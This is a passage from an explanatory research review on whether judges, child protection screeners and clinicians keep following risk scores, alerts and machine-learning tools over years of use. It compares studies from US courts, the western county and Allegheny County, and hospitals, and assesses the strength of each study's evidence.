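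Many judges had a practical reason for not following the recommendation. Seven in ten rated the alternatives in their area, such as drug treatment, as less than adequate, and three-quarters said that better access would change how they sentenced. One described a thirteen-week wait for a first appointment with local mental health services. Sentencing data support these complaints: judges used alternatives without jail more often in places with more treatment available. Adherence could therefore fall when a treatment program closes, even if judges trust the score as much as before.

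New judges in Virginia saw two slides about the tool in a 26-slide presentation before they took office, and received no further training on it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the early training sessions were part of the reason judges responded to the tool. If so, judges appointed later had much less encouragement to use it. Six in ten judges in the survey thought that requiring a written reason for refusing an alternative sentence would lead to more alternative sentences, but two-thirds opposed such a rule, and some complained about the extra paperwork.

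### New York City from 2020 to 2023

The New York City Criminal Justice Agency has advised judges on pretrial release since the 1970s. In late 2019 it introduced a new tool that scores people from 0 to 25, with higher scores for those more likely to return to court. The tool recommends release on recognizance (release without bail or supervision) for most people. For others, it either advises judges to consider all options or recommends against release on recognizance.

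*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) covers 251,917 arraignments (the hearings at which judges first decide on release) from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release on recognizance in 88% of them. Judges agreed with that recommendation in 83% of misdemeanor cases, 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases. They were much more willing to follow advice against release, and did so in 96% of the violent felony cases where the tool gave it.

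The table gives the share of recommendations for release on recognizance that judges followed.

| Charge | City, 2021 | City, 2023 | Queens, 2021 | Queens, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 31% | 30% | 38% | 27% |
| Nonviolent felony | 54% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Misdemeanor | 84% | 82% | 86% | 78% |

The citywide changes are small, but the figures begin more than a year after the new tool arrived. Goh and colleagues cite earlier research in which agreement in violent felony cases fell from 44% in the first months of 2020, before the pandemic, to 33% in the last quarter. Combined with the later figures, that is a fall of 11 points within the first year and about 3 more over the next three years. This resembles the early decline in Kentucky, but 2020 is a poor year for judging the effect of a new tool because the pandemic disrupted the courts from mid-March and a major reform of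 the state's bail law had only just begun.

Changes in the mix of cases may have hidden part of the later decline. In violent felony cases, the raw rate at which judges followed a recommendation for release fell by only 1 point from 2021 to 2023. After adjusting for charges, criminal history, housing and other characteristics, Goh and colleagues found that judges became 5 points less likely to follow one. The people arraigned in 2023 must have had, on balance, characteristics that made judges more willing to release them. What judges chose instead is less clear. The citywide estimates suggest that they used bail less and supervised release more, but the borough estimates suggest that bail increased in every borough except Staten Island.

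An amendment to the bail law in 2022 may have given judges more reasons to override the tool. The amendment required them to consider, in every case, any history of violating protection orders or of using or possessing guns, and whether the alleged crime involved "serious harm". Goh and colleagues did not test its effect. The amendment cannot fully explain the decline, because it applied across the city, while agreement in violent felony cases fell by 11 points in Queens and rose from 26% to 35% in Staten Island. Agreement also did not fall unusually far in gun cases. It dropped by 4 points for violent felonies involving firearms, from 14% to 10%, and by the same amount for burglary.

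Local practice more plausibly explains the differences between boroughs. Each borough elects its own district attorney, and older research cited by Goh and colleagues found that prosecutors' requests strongly influenced New York judges. If prosecutors in Queens changed what they asked for, judges there could have agreed with the tool less often without changing their view of it. The study was not designed to test this.

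Goh and colleagues also warn that agreement may be coincidental. They had no record of whether judges looked at the recommendation, and the tool recommends release in 92% of misdemeanor cases, so even a judge who ignores it will often agree with it in those cases. The drop in Queens is therefore good evidence that judges there released fewer of the people the tool recommended for release, but weak evidence that they relied on the tool less.

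Most of the disagreement in felony cases was present throughout the period. Even when people charged with violent felonies had a perfect score of 25, judges released only 39% of them on recognizance. The agency's research found that 92% of people charged with violent felonies who were recommended for release and released attended every court date. State law bars judges from setting bail because of a perceived danger to the public, but the charge clearly influenced their decisions in ways that the risk of missing court does not explain. As with young offenders in Virginia, judges seem to have had different aims than the tool's designers from the start.

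### Low adherence from the start

Judges in several other courts often overrode recommendations, either soon after a tool was introduced or at the only time anyone counted. Garrett and Monahan describe a journalist's 2016 review of more than 1,500 cases in Chicago, where judges went against a new pretrial tool 85% of the time. Judges required bail for 98% of people accused of illegally possessing a gun, although the tool recommended it in only about 5% of those cases. In Harris County, Texas, a federal court found that judges departed from the pretrial agency's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. A single count cannot show a trend, but the Chicago figure shows that judges can reject a tool while it is still new.

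Pennsylvania's parole board began receiving machine-learning forecasts in 2013. According to Garrett and Monahan, an evaluation by the criminologist Richard Berk found that the board released roughly the same proportion of people whether or not the forecasts were available. The board may have ignored them, or it may already have been using much the same information. Who gets released can also change while the release rate stays the same, as happened with incarceration in Virginia, so this result alone does not prove that the forecasts had no influence.

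New Jersey is Garrett and Monahan's main example of a more lasting change. As it moved away from money bail, the state adopted the Public Safety Assessment, the tool Kentucky had used since 2013, and gave judges a detailed framework for turning scores into decisions. Its pretrial jail population fell roughly 44%, from almost 9,000 people in 2016 to about 5,000 at the end of 2018. Garrett and Monahan suggest that the framework may explain why the reform worked better there than elsewhere. But jail numbers measure adherence only indirectly, because they also depend on the number of arrests, the length of cases and what the new bail law allows. The figures also stop about two years after the reform, which is too early to rule out a slow decline in adherence like Kentucky's.

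## Did child protection workers keep using risk scores?

Researchers have studied how child protection staff used a risk score over several years in two American counties. In both counties, the score played no part in some decisions. In a county in the western United States, it slightly changed decisions about low-risk children, and this effect seems to have shrunk over time. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, some early effects also weakened, but one lasted at least three years among the highest-scoring families. Staff investigate most of these families by default.

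### Choosing which reports to investigate

Suppose a teacher phones a county hotline because a seven-year-old keeps coming to school hungry and in dirty clothes. Staff can "screen in" the report, and the agency will investigate, or screen it out, and the agency will do nothing further. American agencies investigate around half of the reports they receive. Screening out the wrong report can leave a child in danger, while a needless investigation strains a family and often carries a stigma.

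Both counties give staff a score from 1 to 20, based mainly on how likely a court is to remove the child from home within two years. The scores come from statistical risk models rather than newer AI systems, but these models use far more information than Kentucky's twelve-question checklist. The western county's model uses 460 facts, and most of its predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection.

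The model leaves out the new report by design. A family with no history with the agency could get a low score even if the child had described a beating that morning. Staff who override a low score may know something the model leaves out, so perfect adherence would be a bad sign.

### Mornings with a score, afternoons without

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied the western county, which launched its tool on December 16, 2021. A supervisor and up to three caseworkers discuss up to four reports in an hour-long meeting, which leaves about 15 minutes for each. They can screen a report out, send it for an informal assessment or order a formal investigation. If a formal investigation confirms the allegation, the state usually puts the finding on a register, which can bar the person from certain jobs.

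The supervisor could open a dashboard that showed the score, a color from green to red, and a label from "very low" to "very high". The county asked supervisors to treat the score as one more piece of information and attached no recommendation to it.

The dashboard worked in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones because of a technical limit in the county's software. Staff under the same law and managers therefore made some decisions with the score and some without it on the same days. The data cover about 130,000 observations from October 2020 to September 2023, with each child named in a report counted separately. The main estimates use only about 22,800 of these, because the county's records often did not identify the supervisor.

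The table shows how the share of children screened in changed when the score was available. The figures are sums of the coefficients from the version of the analysis with the most controls.

| Risk label | Change in share screened in |
|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 points |
| Low | −4.0 points |
| Medium | −2.2 points |
| High | +4.8 points |
| Very high | +1.6 points |

For very-low-risk children, the estimated drop ranged from 3.6 to 5.8 points depending on the controls, and the drop in the version shown here could be due to chance. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score affected only lower-risk cases. The rise of almost 5 points for high-risk children makes that conclusion less certain, although they do not test whether the rise differs from zero.

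They also conclude that teams sent more of the cases they screened in to informal assessment, but the same estimates do not support this. Informal assessments of very-low-risk children fell by about 5 points when the score was available, and formal investigations barely changed.

The labels themselves had little effect. Haim and Vaithianathan found no jump in decisions at most of the boundaries between them. Crossing from "high" to "very high" made both screening in and formal investigation more likely, but crossing from "very low" to "low" made screening in less likely, which is hard to explain.

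A larger problem is that nobody knows how mornings and afternoons compared before the launch. The paper's abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which would subtract any earlier gap, but according to its limitations section, unreliable timestamps made this kind of estimate impossible. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, even though the average risk score was 11 in both sessions. If the score mainly made teams more lenient, it cannot explain the higher morning rate. The two sessions probably differed in other ways, so the size of the tool's effect is uncertain.

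### Did the effect fade?

Haim and Vaithianathan report that the effects were concentrated in the early months and weakened later. They give no separate estimates for the two periods, so the size and timing of the decline are unknown.

A constant difference between mornings and afternoons would not create a false decline, because it would affect the early and later gaps equally. Imprecision is a more serious concern. The estimate for very-low-risk children has a standard error of 2.3 points. Splitting the data into two equal periods would raise this to about 3.3 points for each period, and to about 4.6 for the difference between them. The effect would have to change by roughly 9 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, but the whole effect was only about 4 points. The decline is plausible, but the published figures are weak evidence for it.

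If the effect did fade, staff had not simply stopped looking at the score. Use of the dashboard increased over time, which surprised Haim and Vaithianathan because their conversations with staff had suggested otherwise. They offer three explanations:

- Staff came to disregard the score even when they opened it.
- Staff absorbed the tool's logic and no longer needed to see the score.
- The predictions became less accurate, perhaps because the pandemic changed which families people reported.

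The third explanation is the least convincing. Staff would have had to notice the loss of accuracy, but the score predicts removals over two years, and the data cover less than two years after the launch.

The other two are hard to tell apart because both would close the gap between mornings and afternoons. In this invented example, teams without a score would screen in 40% of low-risk children.

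| Period | Morning | Afternoon | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First months | 34% | 40% | 6 points |
| Later, if staff disregard the score | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Later, if staff have absorbed its logic | 34% | 34% | 0 |

The score no longer has any influence if staff disregard it, but if they have learned to apply its logic themselves, it influences every session, even those where nobody can see it.

### Could afternoon staff have learned from the mornings?

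Afternoon teams had many chances to learn from morning sessions because staff signed up for whichever sessions suited their schedules. The same person could see scores on Monday morning and decide without them on Thursday afternoon.

Caseworkers saw few scores, though, because screening was a side duty they performed several times a month. A caseworker who attended four sessions a month, half of them in the morning, would have seen at most eight scores a month, or about 160 by September 2023. That is far too few scores to learn how 460 facts combine, but it may be enough to learn that families with long child protection histories get high scores. Since that history provides most of the model's predictive power, even this crude rule could bring afternoon decisions closer to the score.

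Haim and Vaithianathan are inconsistent about whether absorption explains the decline. They suggest it as a reason, but call it unlikely when they discuss threats to their method, because staff used the tool so rarely. Absorption would also take time, since staff would have to learn, so it could better explain a gap that closed after a year than one that closed within a few months.

If absorption had been widespread, the county as a whole should have screened in fewer low-risk children after the launch. Haim and Vaithianathan saw no substantial change in overall rates at that point. This is slight evidence against absorption, but a 4-point change in one group could be easy to miss in a graph of all cases. A better test would compare the afternoon decisions of supervisors who had led many morning sessions with those of supervisors who had led few. If only the first group's decisions moved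 closer to the score, absorption would be the better explanation. Without that test, disregard seems somewhat more likely to explain an early decline, and either could explain a later one.

Haim and Vaithianathan infer from the decline that a tool may change very little if staff are free to ignore it, and that it may need a rule about its use to have more effect. They suggest that agencies could make screening in the default for every high-risk report and ask teams for reasons when they decide otherwise. Allegheny County had introduced a similar rule years earlier.

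### Allegheny County's first year and a half

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse as the state defines it. Staff choose whether to investigate other reports, most of which concern neglect, and they use the tool's risk score only for these. A call screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (2024), the county's review of research, says that screeners are always free to treat the score as one part of a wider judgment about risk.

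In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) tracked the county's monthly figures from August 2013 to spring 2018. They started the "after" period in December 2016, leaving out the tool's first four months, when the county showed a score only if a child named in the report already appeared in its records.

The main measure was the accuracy of decisions to screen in. A decision counted as accurate if the agency took further action after investigating, or if someone reported the child again within two months. Accuracy jumped by 10.2 percentage points at the launch (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 13.2) and then began to fall.

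Accuracy was already falling by about 0.19 points a month before the launch, and afterwards it fell by 0.47 points a month. Over the 15 months to March 2018, the extra 0.28 points a month would have removed about 4 of the 10 points gained. The confidence interval for the change in trend runs from a decline 0.66 points a month faster to one 0.10 points a month slower. The fastest decline in that range would have removed almost the whole gain by March 2018, while the slowest would have added 1.5 points to it. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince say the effect "appeared to partially attenuate", which fits the central estimate, but the data are also consistent with no fading.

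Measured accuracy could fall even if screeners used the score as much as before. Investigators, who never see the score, decide whether a family needs further action, so accuracy would fall if they became more reluctant to open cases.

Something like this seems to have happened later. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, compared the period from October 2019 to March 2021 with the years before the tool. Among the reports that staff screened in, the share that led to services for the family was 8 percentage points lower in the later period. The share also fell among abuse reports, where the score had no role in screening, so at least part of the decline probably came from other changes in policy or practice.

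The number of investigations followed a different pattern from accuracy. The share of children whom staff screened in was falling by 0.45 percentage points a month before the launch and was almost flat afterwards. If the decline would otherwise have continued, the tool's effect grew every month and reached nearly 9 points after 15 months. That is a big assumption, because the decline might have stopped without the tool.

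At the same time, the county also lowered the age limit for mandatory home visits from under seven to under four and gave call screeners a larger role in recommending decisions. Differences between long-serving screeners and the rest of the staff may also have contributed to the change in the average.

### The effect that lasted

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) covers Allegheny's screening decisions until September 2019, three years after the tool's launch. The sample contains almost 80,000 reports from 2010 onward that staff could choose whether to screen in for investigation. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a report if it involved a Black child than if it involved only White children. The tool narrowed this gap by 3.3 percentage points on average.

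The yearly estimates, unlike the average, show that the gap narrowed sharply in the year of the launch and then widened again. Among reports with scores above 17, it narrowed by 6 points, or about 65% of its original size, and remained narrower in later years.

Staff see a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of a number for most of these high-scoring reports. The notice appears when the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger. The default is then to screen the report in, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to. Most other reports come with a number and no default. A "Low Risk Protocol" recommends screening out some low-scoring reports that involve only older children, but staff can override it without special approval. It initially covered only 4% of reports.

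The racial gap is an indirect measure of the tool's influence. It could widen because the mix of reports changed, even if staff used the score as much as before. But an outside cause would have to make the improvement fade overall yet last among high-scoring reports, in the same office and over the same years. The default is a more natural explanation, because staff had to take an extra step to go against it.

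A default alone may not be enough to keep people following recommendations, because Kentucky's judges moved away from theirs within a few years. The judges could override it without anyone's approval, whereas screeners in Allegheny needed a supervisor's. That may explain why the effect lasted longer in Allegheny, but courts and child protection agencies differ in many other ways. For example, screening in is the cautious choice for staff who fear blame, but releasing a defendant is risky for a judge.

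Screeners also seem to have checked the score instead of following it blindly. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which examined Allegheny's screeners after the launch. The screeners' decisions moved closer to the scores, but screeners were less likely to follow a score when a technical fault had made it wrong. These results are more direct evidence of reliance than the accuracy figures because they concern how screeners responded to the tool, but they do not show whether that reliance lasted.

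### Later versions of the tool

Allegheny has updated its model several times, which makes it harder to measure time since adoption. Rittenhouse and colleagues date the first major update to November 2018 and another to January 2019. The 2023 evaluation uses October 2019 as its starting point, which Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince call the full implementation of the updated tool. A screener in 2020 could therefore have used the tool for four years but the current version for only a few months.

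In that evaluation, reports were about 2 percentage points more likely to be screened in than before the county had any tool. Most of the rise came from reports under the High Risk Protocol. This suggests that the default still influenced decisions 3 to 4.5 years after the original launch.

The 2023 evaluation is weaker evidence that the effect had held steady, because it compares averages from two periods and, unlike the 2019 evaluation, does not track monthly trends. The effect could have faded by 2018 and returned with the new version of the tool. In Kentucky, release without money bail rose again for a time when the state changed tools. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also warn that they cannot fully separate the tool's effect from those of other policy changes and COVID-19.

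### A comparison group in the later years

The law keeps the score out of decisions to investigate abuse reports in Allegheny, so these reports can serve as a comparison group even after everyone has adopted the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues used them to study what happened after screening. They estimate that the tool reduced the racial gap in removals from home within three months by 1.7 percentage points, or about 48%. The estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only at the looser 10% level.

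Staff have to investigate every abuse report, so these reports cannot show whether staff kept using the score to decide what to investigate. Only the western county has cases from the later months in which staff made that decision without the score. An outside event, such as a child's death in the news, would affect both sessions, so it would be a less likely explanation for a narrowing gap between them than for the decline in Kentucky after June 2013, where researchers have no such comparison.

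Random assignment would also remove doubts about differences between mornings and afternoons. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a trial that randomly gave child protection workers access to a risk score. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, access reduced the number of children who went to the hospital with injuries. The results suggested that the score freed workers to concentrate on other important details in the report. If so, a score can improve decisions without making them match it more closely, and a low adherence rate would not show that workers had stopped using it. The average effect cannot show whether the benefit faded. To tell whether workers were disregarding the score or had absorbed its lessons, an agency would need to withhold scores from some teams for several years.

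## What happens to clinicians' responses to alerts and medical AI over time?

Hospitals have randomly assigned doctors to work with or without computer prompts for a year or more. Courts and child protection agencies rarely run comparable trials. In some of the hospital trials the effect of the prompts faded within months, and in at least one it lasted for two years. The evidence that doctors respond less when they receive many alerts is stronger than the evidence that they respond less to any single alert over time. Most of this research concerns prompts based on simple rules. Newer studies of machine-learning tools, such as sepsis warnings, mainly measure accuracy and average effects, which cannot show whether clinicians' responses change over years of use.

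### Two causes of alert fatigue

A clinical alert is a warning or suggestion that appears on screen while a clinician orders a drug or opens a patient's record. If a doctor orders amoxicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy, for example, the software shows a warning, and the doctor can cancel the order or override the warning and carry on. Other alerts are reminders, for example that a patient is due for a flu vaccine.

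Alert fatigue means that clinicians respond less to alerts because they have seen so many. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite earlier research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. They distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue: overload, in which a doctor gets too many alerts to pick out the ones that matter, and desensitization, in which a doctor gets used to a particular alert.

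Suppose a hospital introduces one new alert and changes nothing else for two years. If habituation is the main problem, doctors will respond to that alert less and less, but if overload is, their response should stay level until the hospital adds more alerts. Hospitals can reduce overload by removing uninformative alerts, and counter habituation by retiring or redesigning old ones.

Alert fatigue can be dangerous. *Study: Half of CDS prescription alert overrides are inappropriate* (Fierce Healthcare) describes a two-year-old boy whose record listed an allergy to sulfonamide antibiotics. Staff overrode more than 100 allergy alerts to give him other drugs. When a new allergy alert appeared, they kept giving him an inappropriate drug, which helped make his condition worse, and he later died.

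Still, many overrides are correct. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety website, summarizes a study of more than 150,000 allergy warnings in one health system. Clinicians overrode about 80% of them, and independent reviewers judged more than 96% of those overrides appropriate, often because the patient had already taken the drug without harm.

### Does a single alert wear out?

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks. The physicians received an alert when a patient might be suitable for a clinical trial that was recruiting. Their response rate fell by 2.7% with each time period but was still between 30% and 40% at the end.

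Later accounts disagree about how quickly physicians' response rate to the alerts fell. Ancker and colleagues describe a fall of 2.7% a week, while Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* gives 2.7% every two weeks, from a starting rate of about 50%. Only the second version fits the final figures. Over 36 weeks, a fall of 2.7% every two weeks would take a rate of 50% down to about 31%, while the same fall every week would take it down to about 19%. The physicians' response rate therefore fell by roughly a third in eight months.

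Physicians were randomly assigned to receive the alert or not, but the drop in responses is a trend within the group that received it. The drop may reflect habituation, or physicians may have referred their most suitable patients early and then seen alerts for patients who had already declined or were a poor match.

*Improving residents' compliance with standards of ambulatory care* (Demakis, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2000) reports a trial at 12 US Veterans Affairs medical centers, where 275 doctors in training were randomly assigned to work with or without reminders about 13 standards of care. Over 17 months, doctors with reminders gave the proper care at 17.9% of the visits where a patient needed it, compared with 12.2% for the others. The reminders' effect, 5.7 percentage points overall, shrank during the trial even though the reminders stayed on.

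This is better evidence of decay than a falling response rate alone because the study had a comparison group, though the published summary does not give the size of the decline. *Computerized Reminders Boost Doctors' Compliance with Standards of Care* (U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs, 2000) reports that the researchers thought doctors in busy clinics might have begun to neglect the reminders. The gap between the groups could also have narrowed because doctors without reminders improved with experience or learned from colleagues who received reminders.

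An earlier trial found a more durable effect. *Reminders to Physicians from an Introspective Computer Medical Record* (McDonald, Hui and colleagues, 1984) reports a two-year experiment in a general medicine clinic, using 1,490 rules that physicians had written. Doctors with reminders took 49% of the actions that the rules called for, compared with 29% for doctors without them. Relias Media's *Forget to prescribe that flu shot?* quotes the researchers' conclusion that the reminders had a "strong and persistent effect". The doctors kept responding even though the computer found reasons for six different actions per patient. A two-year average could hide some decline, but the 20-point difference is far larger than in the VA trial.

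Dentists responded more like the VA doctors. The review *The effectiveness of guideline implementation strategies in the dental setting* describes a trial of alerts about patients with complex medical conditions. Dental staff followed the guidelines more closely for the first six months, but the improvement did not last.

Ancker and colleagues tested habituation directly with six reminders that a network of New York health centers introduced between 2010 and 2013. They tracked 46 clinicians' monthly acceptance rates from each reminder's first month. Only the reminder about flu vaccines for people over 65 had an early peak in acceptance followed by a drop. That drop was probably seasonal, because patients who come in late in the flu season have often had the vaccine elsewhere. For two other reminders, acceptance rose slowly for six months and then slowly fell. The remaining three had no clear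 pattern.

Ancker and colleagues conclude that habituation did not occur, but six reminders are too few to rule it out. The network had used the same record software since 2003, and a typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year. Clinicians may therefore have already been habituated to reminders in general, which would have lowered their response to a new one from the start without causing any later decline.

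### What happens when the number of alerts grows?

The same study, which covered 112 clinicians and almost 1.3 million reminders, found that acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. For example, if clinicians who get three reminders per visit accept 20% of them, similar clinicians who get four would accept about 14%. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to acceptance.

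These figures compare clinicians with one another, so they do not show that any individual clinician changed. The median acceptance rate changed little, rising from 18.6% in 2010 to 20.9% in 2012 and returning to 18.6% in the first half of 2013.

Acceptance per alert can also fall while clinicians' behavior stays the same. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* compares the 19 weeks before and after the redesign of an on-screen advisory. The new version appeared 4.92 times per patient, up from 1.12, but clinicians clicked the advisory's link 0.67 times per patient in both periods. Clicks per appearance therefore fell from about 0.60 to 0.14.

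Some of what looks like alert fatigue is probably clinicians sticking to an earlier decision about a patient. About a quarter of the reminders in Ancker and colleagues' study were repeats that the same clinician saw for the same patient within a year, and clinicians with more repeats accepted fewer reminders. When clinicians had overridden the first reminder, they overrode 88% of the later ones, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first.

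*Alert override as a habitual behavior* proposes that clinicians come to override alerts out of habit, responding to familiar cues on the screen with little conscious thought. This explanation is less reassuring than a considered decision would be, because a doctor acting from habit might also dismiss a new and serious warning, which a more deliberate doctor should still notice.

The clearest evidence on alert volume over time comes from UCLA's clinics. Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses*, followed 418 physicians' responses to one depression alert over 41 months. The alert appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested at least mild depression, and it did not interrupt the physician's work. Physicians could add a diagnosis, open a guideline or record what they had done.

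Physicians responded to 50–60% of these alerts from September 2017 until early 2019, with little change. In June 2019 the average number of other alerts appearing in the same visit doubled, from 0.6 to 1.2. The response rate then began to decline gradually, before a major software upgrade in November 2019 and before the pandemic.

Murad and colleagues also counted the non-medication alerts each physician had seen in the previous 90 days. After adjusting for differences between patients and physicians, they found that the odds of a response were 62% lower for physicians who had seen more than 720 alerts than for those who had seen fewer than 125. That would lower a 50% chance of responding to about 28%. The result held when they compared visits to the same physician, so differences between heavily and lightly alerted physicians do not explain it. Physicians who had seen between 125 and 333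 alerts responded slightly more often than those who had seen fewer than 125.

The response fell over the same period that the total number of alerts grew, so something else that changed in 2019 could also have contributed. The response was stable for a long time at the start, which is evidence against simple habituation, because habituation should have begun to lower it well before the other alerts multiplied. The measure also counted physicians as not responding if they treated a patient's depression without clicking anything in the alert.

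### Override rates over many years

Some hospitals have override rates that reach back much further than these trials. The table shows the rates for two groups of hospitals.

| Hospitals | Type of alert | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VA Puget Sound | Critical drug interaction | 88% (2001) | 87% (2006) |
| VA Puget Sound | Drug allergy | 69% (2001) | 81% (2006) |
| Brigham and Women's | Drug allergy | About 50% (1995) | About 80% (2002) |
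| Brigham and Women's and Massachusetts General | Drug allergy | 83% (2004) | 88% (2013) |

The 2001 figures for VA Puget Sound, in Washington State, come from *Characteristics and override rates of order checks*, which partly attributes the high override rates to alerts about skin creams and renewals of existing prescriptions. Researchers repeated the count in 2006. The override rate for drug interaction alerts looks stable, but the first count included only 108 of these alerts and the second only 85, so the comparison could have missed a real change of nine percentage points in either direction.

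The rise in overrides of allergy alerts is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Over the same five years, allergy alerts rose from 0.25% of orders to 1.13%. Clinicians may have overridden more of them because they were overloaded. The additional alerts may also have been less relevant, in which case clinicians could have overridden more of them without changing their standard.

*High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015) describes a rise in the share of drug allergy alerts that clinicians in Boston overrode, from about 50% in 1995 to about 80% in 2002 and about 90% in 2013. The 2013 figure covers only opioids, the drugs whose allergy alerts doctors override most. For all drugs, *Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records*, also by Topaz, Seger and colleagues, reports a smaller rise, from 83.3% in 2004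 to 87.6% in 2013. Most of the increase since 1995 therefore happened by 2002.

Repeated alerts could account for much of the later rise in the override rate. Clinicians overrode 77.4% of first-time alerts and 89.7% of repeats. With those two rates held constant, the overall rate would have risen from 83.3% to 87.6% if repeats had grown from about 48% to about 83% of alerts. Repeats made up 72% of alerts over the whole decade. In about half of the overrides with a recorded reason, the clinician noted that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

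Override rates this high leave little room for further increases, but some hospitals have had higher rates. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, of which clinicians overrode 98.9%. Patients with alerts had an average of 11 each. These data do not continue the Boston series, so the difference in override rates is not a trend.

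None of these figures comes from following the same clinicians over time, and none measures influence. In a randomized hospital trial, *Effectiveness of a Hospital-Based Computerized Decision Support System*, doctors acted on 38.0% of the reminders they received. In the control group, where the system generated reminders but didn't show them, doctors took the suggested action in 33.7% of cases. The reminders' influence was therefore only about 4 percentage points. *Overview of systematic reviews of the effectiveness of reminders* cites a similar median improvement for on-screen reminders, 4.2 points across 32 comparisons. When influence is this small, reminders could lose all of it and a hospital's adherence rate would barely change.

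### Do clinicians respond more when hospitals remove alerts?

If overload is the problem, clinicians should respond more once a hospital removes the least useful alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a study by Simpao and colleagues in which a pediatric hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. Pharmacists went from overriding 93% of alerts to overriding 86%, so the share they accepted doubled to 14%.

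The same figures could have arisen even if no pharmacist paid more attention. Suppose pharmacists accept 7 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital then removes 50 that they always override. They still accept 7, but out of 50, so the acceptance rate rises from 7% to 14%. To show that pruning restores attention, a hospital would have to find that clinicians accept a larger share of the alerts it kept than they did before.

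Starting with few alerts may work better than removing them later. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* describes a system with a small set of targeted rules, which produced 18,666 alerts from about 2.7 million drug orders between December 2013 and July 2015. Doctors overrode only 15% of the alerts. One rule, about the fluid used to dissolve the stomach drug esomeprazole, accounted for 44% of the overrides because doctors rejected its alerts 98% of the time. They still accepted about 91% of the other alerts, at least on average over the period.

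Neither study shows how long clinicians keep responding at a high rate after alerts become fewer. Hospitals can also rank alerts by severity, require a reason for overriding serious ones, or use machine learning to suppress alerts that a doctor is likely to ignore. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review, reports that single-site studies have found each of these feasible. Suppressing alerts based on past behavior is risky because a doctor who wrongly ignores a warning would then stop seeing it.

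### Machine-learning warnings for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and delaying treatment raises the risk of death. Many hospitals use models that repeatedly estimate each patient's risk of sepsis and alert staff when it crosses a threshold. These models use far more information than an allergy rule, but they can produce just as many false alarms. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a test of a widely used commercial model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model flagged only 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

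False alerts remain a problem in newer versions of sepsis prediction models. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that alerts were most frequent right after admission. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would have greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the rest would still have been false.

Silencing alerts can also suppress the ones that matter. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated silencing at one regional health system, and the model's accuracy score fell to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Patients who developed sepsis often had an early false alarm, which suppressed a later alert closer to when they needed treatment. Reducing alerts this way may therefore keep staff attentive but make the warnings less useful.

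Clinicians do act on some of these tools. A 2025 review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, covered 11 studies, three of which measured care or patient outcomes in practice. In one of them, a randomized trial in Thailand, 68% of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had the machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under standard care. In a study of another system, TREWS, at five American hospitals, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours. But clinicians chose which alerts to confirm quickly, so the alert may not have caused the whole difference.

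These results show that staff can respond usefully to a machine-learning alert, but they are averages, so the effect could already have been fading. Researchers would have to report the gap between the groups month by month to find out.

Clinicians' opinions suggest that they resist some tools before fatigue develops. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes interviews and questionnaires with 21 leaders at 15 American medical centers, who reported more distrust and confusion about machine-learning sepsis tools than about rule-based ones. Many doctors in training also find existing sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful, according to *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*. Staff who distrust a tool from the start may have low adherence that never falls much further, like Chicago's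 judges, who overrode their new pretrial tool in 85% of cases.

Sepsis tools therefore produce frequent alerts, many of them repeated or wrong, the same conditions that accompanied weak responses from clinicians in the older research. It is reasonable to expect a similar decline where hospitals let false alarms accumulate, but average trial results are not evidence that it has happened.

### How far do alerts resemble risk scores?

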